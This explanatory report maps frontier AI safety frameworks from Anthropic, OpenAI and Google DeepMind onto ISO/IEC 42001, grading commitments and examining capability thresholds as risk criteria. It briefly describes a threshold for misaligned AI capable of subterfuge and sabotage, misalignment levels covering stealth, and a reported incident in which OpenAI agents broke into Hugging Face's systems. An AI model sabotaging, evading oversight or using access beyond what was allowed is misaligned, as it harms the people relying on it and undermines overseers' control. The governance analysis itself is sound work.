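# Mapping frontier AI safety frameworks onto the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001

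## The two kinds of document and how to compare them

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing work on artificial intelligence (AI). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI-based products or services. Accredited auditors can certify that an organisation meets the standard, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has this certification.

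Developers of the most capable, or "frontier", AI models publish their own safety frameworks for the severe risks those models could bring. A framework sets out which dangerous abilities the developer tests for, which safeguards it will add when a model has them and, in some cases, when it will delay or stop. The best-known examples are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers the models of its laboratory Google DeepMind.

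Frontier AI safety frameworks and ISO/IEC 42001 both deal with AI risk and share many terms, including "assessment", "mitigation", "residual risk" and "review". Until someone has compared their wording, a customer or regulator can't safely take a certificate under the standard as evidence that a developer keeps the promises in its framework, or take the framework as evidence that the developer would pass an audit. That comparison has to start from the purpose of each document.

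### The standard

ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) defines a management system as the connected elements an organisation uses to set its policies and objectives, together with the processes for achieving them. An AI management system consists of the policies, roles, processes and records that do this for AI. The standard's requirements apply to the organisation, and no clause contains a test that a model could pass or fail. ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, similarly contains no product specifications.

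ISO gives its management standards a common skeleton, with the same clause numbers and titles and the same core definitions, so that a company can run quality, information security and AI under one system. Clauses 1 to 3 hold the scope, the references and the definitions. The requirements stand in clauses 4 to 10:

- **Clause 4, context.** The organisation must determine the internal and external issues that bear on its AI management system, its own role towards its AI systems and the outside parties whose requirements it will address, and must then document the system's scope.
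- **Clause 5, leadership.** Top management must establish an AI policy, assign responsibilities and authorities, and make the necessary resources available.
- **Clause 6, planning.** The organisation must set its risk criteria, define how it assesses and treats AI risks and how it assesses the consequences of its systems for people and societies, and set objectives.
- **Clause 7, support.** This clause covers resources, competence, awareness, communication and the control of documents and records.
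- **Clause 8, operation.** Here the organisation plans and controls its operations and puts into practice the risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment that it defined under clause 6.
- **Clause 9, performance evaluation.** This covers monitoring and measurement, internal audit, and a review of the whole system by management.
- **Clause 10, improvement.** The organisation must keep improving the system and correct each nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement of the standard or of its own management system.

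Clause 6 is the most important clause for a comparison with a frontier framework. The organisation first sets its own AI risk criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then identifies risks, assesses their possible consequences for itself, for individuals and for societies, estimates a realistic likelihood "where applicable", and compares the result with the criteria. Next it chooses a risk treatment, meaning measures that change the risk, which can include giving up the activity that causes it. Designated management must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. ISO/IEC leaves every value in this sequence to the organisation, so one company could set criteria that another would find reckless and still meet the requirement to have them.

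How binding a passage is depends on its verb and where it appears in the document. Under ISO's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement. Clauses 4 to 10 consist of "shall" sentences and notes. The notes explain or give examples but add no requirements.

Annex A lists 38 controls, a control being any measure that maintains or modifies a risk. ISO/IEC marks the annex "normative", which normally signals binding text, but clause 6.1.3 lets an organisation omit any control that its risk assessment shows to be unnecessary and add controls of its own. The organisation must work out which controls it needs, compare them with the list to make sure that it has overlooked nothing necessary, and write a statement of applicability. This document sets out the organisation's controls and justifies what it has included and excluded.

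Annex B gives guidance on implementing those controls and takes up about half of the standard's 51 pages. It is also labelled "normative", but clause 6.1.3 requires the organisation only to "consider" it. A frontier commitment that matches text in Annex B therefore matches advice, which an organisation can decline after considering it.

Because of these distinctions, a comparison should take its wording from ISO's own text or from a national adoption, such as the Slovenian edition of November 2025, which reproduces the international text unchanged. Consultants' summaries are easier to find and often sensible as advice, but a summary that turns "consider" into "implement", or lists an example from a note as a requirement, changes the result of the comparison in a way readers can't see.

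The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 states, "This document avoids specific guidance on management processes." For risk management and similar processes, an organisation can combine generally accepted frameworks, other international standards and its own experience. It can therefore use a frontier safety framework as part of its AI management system.

### The frameworks

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, with proposing such policies. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version paired levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic pledged to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, but it changed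 that pledge in 2026. GovAI also notes the policy's procedural requirements, such as appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer.

OpenAI (2023) followed with a "beta" of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, the same week as ISO/IEC 42001. Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework on 17 May 2024. Later that month, around the AI summit in Seoul, developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish such frameworks. Google DeepMind (2025) called the commitments an important step towards common standards for evaluating the safety of future models. By late 2025, METR had counted twelve developers with a published framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA, and smaller or regional companies such as Magic, Naver and G42. GovAI traces parts of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE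 Act and the European Union's AI Act to these frameworks.

The frameworks use different terms but share the same basic process. Each sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stated safeguards or decisions once a model reaches them. Google calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels" and derives each one by identifying a foreseeable way a model could lead to severe harm, then working out the smallest set of capabilities the model would need. The developer runs evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold or come close. If it has, the developer applies safeguards against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and against misuse by its users. The company then judges the residual risk and decides whether to go ahead. The frameworks also include governance and disclosure rules, which set out who makes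 this decision and what the public is told about it.

One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For this threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain classifiers that guard against misuse, access controls for trusted users who need an exemption from the classifiers, red-teaming (attacks on its own safeguards to find weaknesses), payments to outsiders who report such weaknesses, and security controls. The clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 are more general and do not mention any weapon, type of attacker or classifier.

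The frameworks are also voluntary, a word Anthropic (2026) used when it announced the third version of its own. Beyond what statute requires, a framework binds a developer only by the developer's own choice, and the developer can amend it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that takes part in the company's governance.

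### Which versions to compare

A comparison with a framework applies to only one version of it, and frameworks change. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, then a complete rewrite, version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Four revisions followed, the latest of which, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026.

A small revision to a framework can make an entry in a mapping wrong. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on its models every three to six months. Before July, it was committed to sharing the unredacted reports with all staff who hold regular clearance. Under version 3.4 of its framework, it must share the unredacted text with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version with the rest of the cleared staff. A mapping based on version 3.3 would therefore list the wrong commitment.

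Google DeepMind's current framework is version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, the latest listed on the company's *Frontier safety* page. It introduced a tier of "Tracked Capability Levels" below the critical capability levels, for risks that Google regards as significant rather than severe. A mapping based on the September 2025 version, 3.0, would omit this tier.

OpenAI's framework is less settled. The latest numbered Preparedness Framework is version 2, of 15 April 2025. In August 2026, the company announced that it would revise the document, after its agents had broken into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and a forthcoming model called Astra had come near the framework's highest threshold for cyber capability. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses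 Frontier RL Training* both describe the revision as a rewrite, and the latter adds that much of the text dates back to 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* puts it more mildly, reporting that OpenAI is "looking to evolve" the framework.

Two weeks later, OpenAI was still applying the old thresholds. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 1 September 2026) placed Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and linked to the company's announcement of the April 2025 version. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI published safeguards for the research, internal deployment and external deployment stages, including training environments without internet access and a mechanism that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. This is a single report from a small Japanese outlet,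 and it is unclear whether the safeguards are part of the rewritten framework or are separate from it. Version 2 remains the text to map, though OpenAI has announced its replacement.

ISO reviews its standards every five years, so the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 42001 may well remain current while developers revise their frontier frameworks several more times.

### Earlier comparisons

The closest existing work is *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an October 2025 research memo led from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000 (general risk management), ISO/IEC 23894 (which applies ISO 31000 to AI), ISO/IEC Guide 51 (safety aspects in standards) and ISO 14971 (risk management for medical devices). The memo compares them at each stage of risk management, from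 the organisation's overall system and risk criteria to the identification, analysis, evaluation and treatment of risks.

Ziosi and colleagues find that, overall, the frameworks and the standards have complementary strengths, and they recommend that future standards for frontier AI combine the two. The frameworks include concrete tools made for frontier AI, such as capability thresholds and triggers for evaluation, and developers can update the frameworks quickly. But they often leave basic matters implicit, including what the developer means by risk, why it put a threshold where it did, and how evaluation results translate into severity and likelihood. The standards provide a mature vocabulary and a systematic procedure that high-stakes industries have used for decades, but they are abstract, were not written with frontier AI in mind, and are slow to change.

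They deliberately left out ISO/IEC 42001. They reason that a management system standard governs how an organisation runs its processes as a whole, and that including one would have made their work less focused because risk management is only one component of it. The decision is fair, but buyers and auditors are most likely to ask about ISO/IEC 42001, because it sets requirements for certification, while ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 offer guidance.

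The findings of Ziosi and colleagues carry over in part. The notes to clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 refer to ISO/IEC 23894 for help with risk management, so an organisation that follows the notes will meet much of what the memo describes, but it need not follow them. For instance, Ziosi and colleagues found that risk management standards call for a justified threshold, but finding out whether a company could hold a certificate without one still requires checking the binding clauses. They also used the 2025 editions of the frameworks, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced theirs.

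The obvious model for a mapping onto ISO/IEC 42001 is the crosswalk from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It lists the outcomes in NIST's own AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations, beside the related passages of ISO/IEC 42001. The crosswalk is useful for finding relevant passages, but it refers to the final draft of the standard rather than the published text, and it contains slips. For example, it matches an outcome on human oversight to "B.3.2 Management review inputs", although B.3.2 covers roles and responsibilities and the inputs to management review are in clause 9.3.2.

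A more serious limitation is that the crosswalk does not grade its matches. One outcome in NIST's framework, Manage 1.1, is a determination of whether the development or deployment of an AI system should proceed, which is one of the most important decisions a frontier developer makes. NIST matches it with passages on the responsible and intended use of AI systems, on processes for responsible design, and on verification and validation. All of these come from Annex B and none from the mandatory clauses 4 to 10, so the decision to proceed corresponds only to guidance that an organisation has to consider. Readers can tell this from the letter B in front of the numbers, but the layout does not separate such matches from those with mandatory clauses.

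OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, announced on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), is a precedent from the developers' side. It restates the company's practices in the terms of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation", and the new document applies the relevant parts of that framework to legal duties.

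The restatement changes some of the content. The Preparedness Framework has three tracked categories of capability. The governance document has four categories of risk, including harmful manipulation and loss of control, and its definition of systemic risk includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. A reader therefore needs both documents, treated separately, to know what OpenAI has committed to.

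ISO/IEC 42001 appears once in OpenAI's document, in a list of standards and laws that have "informed" the company's approach. The document includes no clause numbers or table. OpenAI makes stronger claims in the security chapter, where it describes a programme "aligned with" ISO 27001, the information security standard, and lists ISO 27001 certification among its assurances. Of the three claims, "informed by", "aligned with" and "certified", only the last means that an outside body has checked conformity with a standard's requirements.

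### Splitting, matching and grading

The Oxford memo provides the questions to ask about a framework, and NIST's crosswalk provides the format for the comparison. The comparison also needs a way to record how strongly the standard binds a developer at each point.

The mapping begins with the framework. A single paragraph usually contains several commitments, which may not all map to the standard in the same way. In Anthropic's policy, for example, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval to each Risk Report and then promptly inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Approval and notification need separate entries. Each entry should state who acts, what they do and what event triggers it, and should keep the original verb.

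Statements in frameworks vary in force, as they do in standards, so the verb matters. Anthropic distinguishes what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own. It describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments. OpenAI says it "may solicit" the views of external experts. If the comparison records a recommendation or a "may" as a promise, the framework will look stricter than it is, however carefully the ISO clauses are read.

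The next step is to find the clause that would govern each commitment. A practical test is to suppose that the developer deletes the commitment. If an auditor could then record a nonconformity against a particular clause, the standard *requires* the commitment. If not, but the standard has a place where the developer might put it, such as a risk criterion or an additional control, the standard *accommodates* it. If there is no such place, the commitment is *absent* from the standard. The following entries from Anthropic's policy illustrate the three grades.

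| Commitment or element | Nearest text in ISO/IEC 42001 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Report and the plans that depend on it | Clause 6.1.3: designated management approves the risk treatment plan and accepts residual risks | Required |
| They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Clause 7.4 covers communication; clause 5 places its duties on top management, none on a board | Accommodated |
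| Comparison with competitors' models when these help to justify a decision | Note to clause 4.1 on external issues | Accommodated |
| Recommendations for what all frontier developers should do | None; the requirements concern the organisation's own system | Absent |

The entry on competitors shows why matching by topic words is a mistake. Anthropic may sometimes want to argue from marginal risk, the risk that its model adds when rivals' models are already available. If it judges the industry-wide risk from such systems to be high and relies partly on that argument to go ahead, its Risk Report must include a "competitive landscape analysis" comparing its capabilities and safeguards with those of relevant competitors. The phrase "competitive landscape" also appears under clause 4.1 of the standard, so a keyword search would report a match with a mandatory clause.

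But the phrase appears in a note listing external issues that an organisation can take into account, and it concerns trends in the market for new products and services. A company that sells scheduling software could satisfy clause 4.1 by considering its rivals' prices. An auditor could not use the note to demand a comparison of dangerous capabilities, or object if Anthropic dropped the analysis. Under the standard, a developer may still decide that rivals' models are an external issue relevant to its purpose and include the comparison in its risk assessment.

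A grade of "required" means that the standard demands an element of that kind, but it gives little indication of how demanding the element is. For example, Clause 6.1.3 calls for approval by designated management, so a mid-level manager with the right mandate could give it. Anthropic chose to assign the approval to its chief executive.

The grade "accommodated" is easy to give. The standard lets an organisation add any control it likes, so a generous reading can place almost every safeguard in a frontier framework somewhere within it. Each entry ought therefore to name the place and make clear who decides what goes into it. The grade still differs from "absent", because a developer that writes an accommodated commitment into its AI management system makes it one of the system's own requirements. A later breach is then a nonconformity that the company must correct under clause 10. However,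 the developer can usually remove the commitment by changing its own documents.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not automatically oblige a developer to keep every promise in its published framework, though there is a reasonable argument that it does. Clause 5.2 requires the AI policy to include a commitment to meet "applicable requirements", and ISO/IEC defines a requirement broadly enough to include any stated need or expectation. A published framework creates expectations among customers, governments and the public. But under clause 4.2, the organisation determines which parties are relevant, what they require, and which of those requirements it will address through the AI management system. Until a developer chooses to address its public promises in this way, or a law requires it to, the standard at most accommodates them.

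## Capability thresholds and the clause on risk criteria

When a developer brings its safety framework into an AI management system, the capability thresholds most naturally fit under clause 6.1.1, which requires an organisation to establish and maintain AI risk criteria. Developers set both in advance, but they use capability thresholds to classify models by what they can do and risk criteria to decide which risks to accept.

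### The requirement

Clause 6.1.1 requires risk criteria that help the organisation distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks, carry out risk assessments, treat risks and assess their impacts. The organisation must also determine its risks based on each system's domain, context and intended use, and on the issues it identified under clause 4.1. The clause does not give a numerical limit, a list of harms to cover or a method for setting a limit.

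Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation sets its own risk criteria. Speeki, a compliance company, notes that these criteria follow the organisation's risk appetite and tolerance, and that its methods may be qualitative or quantitative as long as the process is consistent and documented. A European draft standard on AI risk management takes a similar approach. According to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, the draft specifies no acceptable levels of risk. It does require providers' criteria for acceptable risk to be "objective", a word that clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 does not use.

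Whether a risk criterion has to mention likelihood depends on how the standard defines risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes two traditions. General standards such as ISO 31000 define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as harm. Safety standards that follow ISO/IEC Guide 51 define it by the probability and severity of harm. ISO/IEC 42001 uses the broader definition, as do ISO's other management standards, and its clause 6.1.2 calls for an estimate of likelihood only "where applicable".

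Summaries of the standard can omit that qualification. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, writes that the process "must include an assessment of risk likelihood and impact". This is sensible advice, but an auditor following ISO's wording would struggle to record a nonconformity just because a risk criterion lacked a probability.

### The thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. The threshold for non-novel weapons, described above, concerns significant help for people with a basic technical background. The one for novel weapons covers models that can stand in for scarce experts. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes that uses the model to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish. With only the best AI models of 2023, that team would have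 needed to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. These weapons could cause events comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. A system meets the threshold when it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. This depends partly on how an organisation uses the system, so Anthropic heads the column "Capability or usage threshold". The same model could meet the threshold inside an AI company, where it might influence the training of its successors, but not in a customer's call centre.

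The fourth threshold, automated research and development (R&D), is the only one with numbers. In principle it covers any field where fast progress could upset international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research itself. A model can reach the threshold in two ways:

- It could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as "within a factor of 5".
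- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to advance at double the baseline rate, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. The trend must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or about 81-fold. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity is different, since twice the input doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

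OpenAI starts from a definition of harm. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, harm counts as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a type of capability if the risk it creates passes five tests:

1. There is a plausible causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
2. Evaluations can measure capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
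3. The harm would be severe by OpenAI's definition.
4. The outcome is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about at that scale or cost with tools from, for example, 2021.
5. The harm is immediate, or inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Three categories meet the criteria, and each has two levels. A capability is "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it introduces a new kind of route with no ready precedent.

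| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of relevant vulnerabilities | Finds and builds working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
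| AI self-improvement | Equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

The five tests limit what the thresholds can cover. A harm that builds up slowly fails the fifth test, and a danger that no evaluation can yet measure fails the second. OpenAI puts some of the capabilities that fail, such as help with nuclear and radiological threats, into "Research Categories" for further study. ISO/IEC 42001, however, doesn't exempt a risk from assessment because it is hard to measure. A developer would need some criterion, even a rough qualitative one, for the risks that OpenAI's tests filter out.

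Google sets critical capability levels in four domains. Three concern misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The fourth is machine learning R&D, where a model's abilities could reduce society's capacity to manage AI risks in general. The lower tier of tracked levels applies to CBRN threats, machine learning R&D, and misalignment, where it covers stealth and situational awareness. Google DeepMind added the manipulation level in September 2025. AINews' *DeepMind Expands Frontier Safety Framework with New AI Risk Domains* described it as covering models that could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

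Google's framework also contains a rule for accepting risk, which makes its form the closest of the three to clause 6.1.1. Google DeepMind (2025) presented "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" as part of the September 2025 revision. In the current version, if a model reaches none of the levels, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment, since the model should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to a severe scenario. For a model that has reached a misuse level, Google accepts external deployment if safeguards have brought the residual risk "to an acceptable level" and security is adequate. It bases this judgement on factors such as how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, what other public models can do, and how frequent and severe related harms have been.

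This criterion is usable for models below every level but circular for models above them, because it uses the word "acceptable" to define what is acceptable. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the latest version an improvement overall but finds that it still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

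### Ability as a stand-in for risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that a level of capability can serve as a criterion for risk. It defines a risk acceptance criterion as any condition under which an organisation finds a risk acceptable. Many of the criteria other industries use include no probability. For instance, a company may have to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", use the best available technology or obtain the consent of the people affected. A capability threshold also sets a condition, because the developer may proceed if the model is below the threshold, or if it is above and adequate safeguards are in place.

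The practical argument for capability thresholds is that capabilities are easier to measure than risk. Koessler and colleagues list several reasons why frontier AI risks are hard to estimate. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the events that matter most are rare and extreme. Researchers poorly understand how the models work and why they fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between developers, who know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on hostile groups. A precise probability estimate based on such evidence might be less useful than a clear finding that a model can or can't do something.

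Another advantage of a threshold is that a developer can fix it before seeing the results. Once a model is finished, the company has strong incentives to decide that whatever risk it poses is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues make this point in favour of numerical risk limits, but it applies to any threshold set in advance. They add that a numerical limit gives a company a reason to produce artificially low risk estimates. A capability threshold similarly tempts a company to test weakly, though outsiders with access to the model can at least repeat a test.

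This advantage depends on how precisely the developer has defined the threshold. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The factor of 5 is fixed in advance, but what counts as "significantly" helping a novice is largely left to judgement at the time.

The main objection to capability thresholds is that they leave out likelihood. Koessler and colleagues observe that developers mostly ask whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and seldom how probable that harm is. A threshold set this way can be too strict, because hostile groups may have no access to the model or society may have strengthened its defences. It can also be too lax, because the risk from a model increases if more people attempt an attack, even when the model's capabilities stay the same. Ziosi and colleagues add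 in *Open Problems* that safeguards become harder to justify and calibrate when a developer no longer ties them to a concrete scenario of harm.

OpenAI's text mentions likelihood but gives no scale for it. It associates the High biological level with a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of terror attacks using known agents. For models above a threshold, OpenAI evaluates how likely severe harm is in deployment, taking its safeguards into account, and deploys them only when the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophe. Both companies' risk criteria are qualitative, and neither includes a number that would settle a disagreement over "sufficiently" or "significantly".

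Another weakness is that levels with the same name may represent different amounts of risk in different domains. Koessler and colleagues warn that developers may unintentionally set their thresholds at different levels of risk and so distribute their safety effort inconsistently. OpenAI's table shows how this can happen. The High level for biology corresponds to more frequent terror attacks, whereas OpenAI treats High for self-improvement mainly as a milestone by which it should have made significant progress on investments in safety and security.

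Comparing companies is even harder. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubled rate of progress, while the speed test in OpenAI's Critical level requires progress five times as fast as in 2024. A developer that tripled its pace through automation could meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's speed test. The number 5 appears in both policies, but it refers to cost in Anthropic's and to speed in OpenAI's.

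*Open Problems*, by Ziosi and colleagues, identifies further gaps. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a safety margin to allow for weak testing, later gains in ability and safeguards that fail. Developers often leave it out, although Google sets alert thresholds that warn it before a model reaches a critical level. Developers also tend to judge risks one at a time, and it is unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Finally, measures of ability are a poor guide to harms that don't show in a model's performance, such as harms to fundamental rights. ISO/IEC 42001 covers consequences for individuals and societies in general, so even a perfect set of frontier thresholds would make up only part of a developer's risk criteria.

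Clause 6.1.1 allows qualitative criteria, so these objections do not disqualify capability thresholds. They suggest, however, that a threshold is incomplete without some account of the risk it represents.

### Stating the tolerance

Aviation regulation provides an example of a complete risk criterion. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to fewer than one per billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one catastrophic event in 114,155 plane-years, assuming continuous flight. The limit, set by a public authority, specifies the harm, a unit of exposure and a maximum frequency, so engineers can calculate whether a design meets it and critics can check the calculation.

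Other industries use more than one risk threshold. UK nuclear regulators, in an example from Koessler and colleagues, treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1,000,000. Across mature industries, the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country, so frontier developers have no single figure to copy. They also lack aviation's long statistical record, and many of the harms they worry about come from deliberate attacks.

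Campos and colleagues propose a way to combine a limit of this kind with capability thresholds. A developer first states its risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity per unit of time. If severity is hard to quantify, the developer can describe a scenario and quantify only its probability, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer then translates the tolerance into two kinds of measurable indicator. Key risk indicators, such as a score on a test of hacking ability, measure how dangerous the model is. Key control indicators measure how well the safeguards work.

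For a given risk tolerance and level of model capability, there is a minimum strength of safeguards that keeps risk within that tolerance, so fixing any two of the three determines the third. In a fictional example, a score of 60% on the hacking benchmark Cybench triggers a stated level of security, which is meant to keep the chance of about $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Campos and colleagues note that effective mitigations for the most serious risks are scarce. A developer therefore often has to work with the safeguards it has and limit the model's capabilities.

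The hard step is linking a test score to a probability of harm. Campos and colleagues suggest breaking a scenario into steps and asking experts to estimate each one. For example, a panel could decide which task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large US company by ten percentage points. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that such links are still difficult to establish with current methods.

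That difficulty explains why the two proposals differ on how strictly a numerical limit should bind developers. Campos and colleagues treat the tolerance as a level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed. Koessler and colleagues would have companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds. Until estimates improve, the limits would inform decisions but not determine them. This more cautious position seems right while an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Under either approach, though, the developer writes down how much risk its threshold is meant to allow, which current frameworks leave out.

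Both papers hold that regulators should ultimately set the limit. Campos and colleagues argue that without such regulation, a developer implicitly sets its risk tolerance through the safeguards it chooses. They want the developer to state the figure openly, consult the public and justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries. Clause 6.1.1 requires none of these steps.

### An illustrative calculation

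A small calculation with invented figures shows how a threshold relates to a risk criterion.

Suppose that 1,000 attempts a year take place worldwide to carry out a biological attack that would kill thousands of people. Without the developer's model, each attempt has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of success. With the model and no safeguards, the chance rises to 1 in 100,000. If the number of attempts stays the same, the expected number of added attacks per year is:

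1,000 × (0.00001 − 0.000001) = 0.009

This amounts to one additional attack every 111 years on average. The developer set a limit of 0.0002 additional attacks a year, or one every 5,000 years, so the model's risk is 45 times the limit.

The capability threshold can be calculated by working backwards from the risk limit. With 1,000 attempts, a limit of 0.0002 allows the chance of success per attempt to rise by 0.0000002, from 1 in a million to 1.2 in a million. The threshold should therefore be set where a model raises an attacker's chance of success by a fifth. A developer that set it at a tenfold increase, which is also a natural reading of "significant help", would allow the added risk to reach 45 times the limit before the threshold took effect.

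Even if the model's abilities stay the same, the result depends heavily on the number of attempts a year, which no test of the model can measure. If there were only 20 attempts a year, the same tenfold improvement would add 0.00018 attacks a year, just within the limit. If instead the model's availability encouraged more people to try, and attempts rose from 1,000 to 2,000 a year, the increase would be 0.019, more than twice the original result.

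The limit itself is also open to challenge. Koessler and colleagues cite the UK Health and Safety Commission, which treats a frequency of 0.0001 a year as unacceptable for accidents that kill 1,000 people during the transport of dangerous substances. The invented limit is twice that frequency. An auditor working from clause 6.1.1 could ask whether the developer had set a criterion and applied it, but the clause gives no basis for requiring a stricter one.

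### What a developer would have to state

For a capability threshold to work as a full risk criterion, the developer has to define the harm and its size, the period and area over which it counts that harm, and the baseline against which it measures the model's effect. It also has to state its assumptions about attempts and success rates, at least as ranges. Finally, it has to set a limit, include a margin for error and explain why it chose that limit.

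Koessler and colleagues suggest that a risk limit covering 12 months would suit a company's yearly cycle, but a project to develop a biological weapon may take several years and would then fall outside that period. The limit probably has to cover the whole world, because developers sell their services globally. The limit for each scenario should also become stricter as the developer divides a risk into more scenarios. US launch regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic release and blast) and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A developer that applied the combined figure to each danger separately would roughly triple the total risk it allowed.

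Developers should also state an increase in risk as an absolute figure. As Koessler and colleagues point out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. "Ten times as likely" is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer gives the starting point. The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. Developers also have to decide whether the baseline includes rivals' models, which becomes important for pause conditions.

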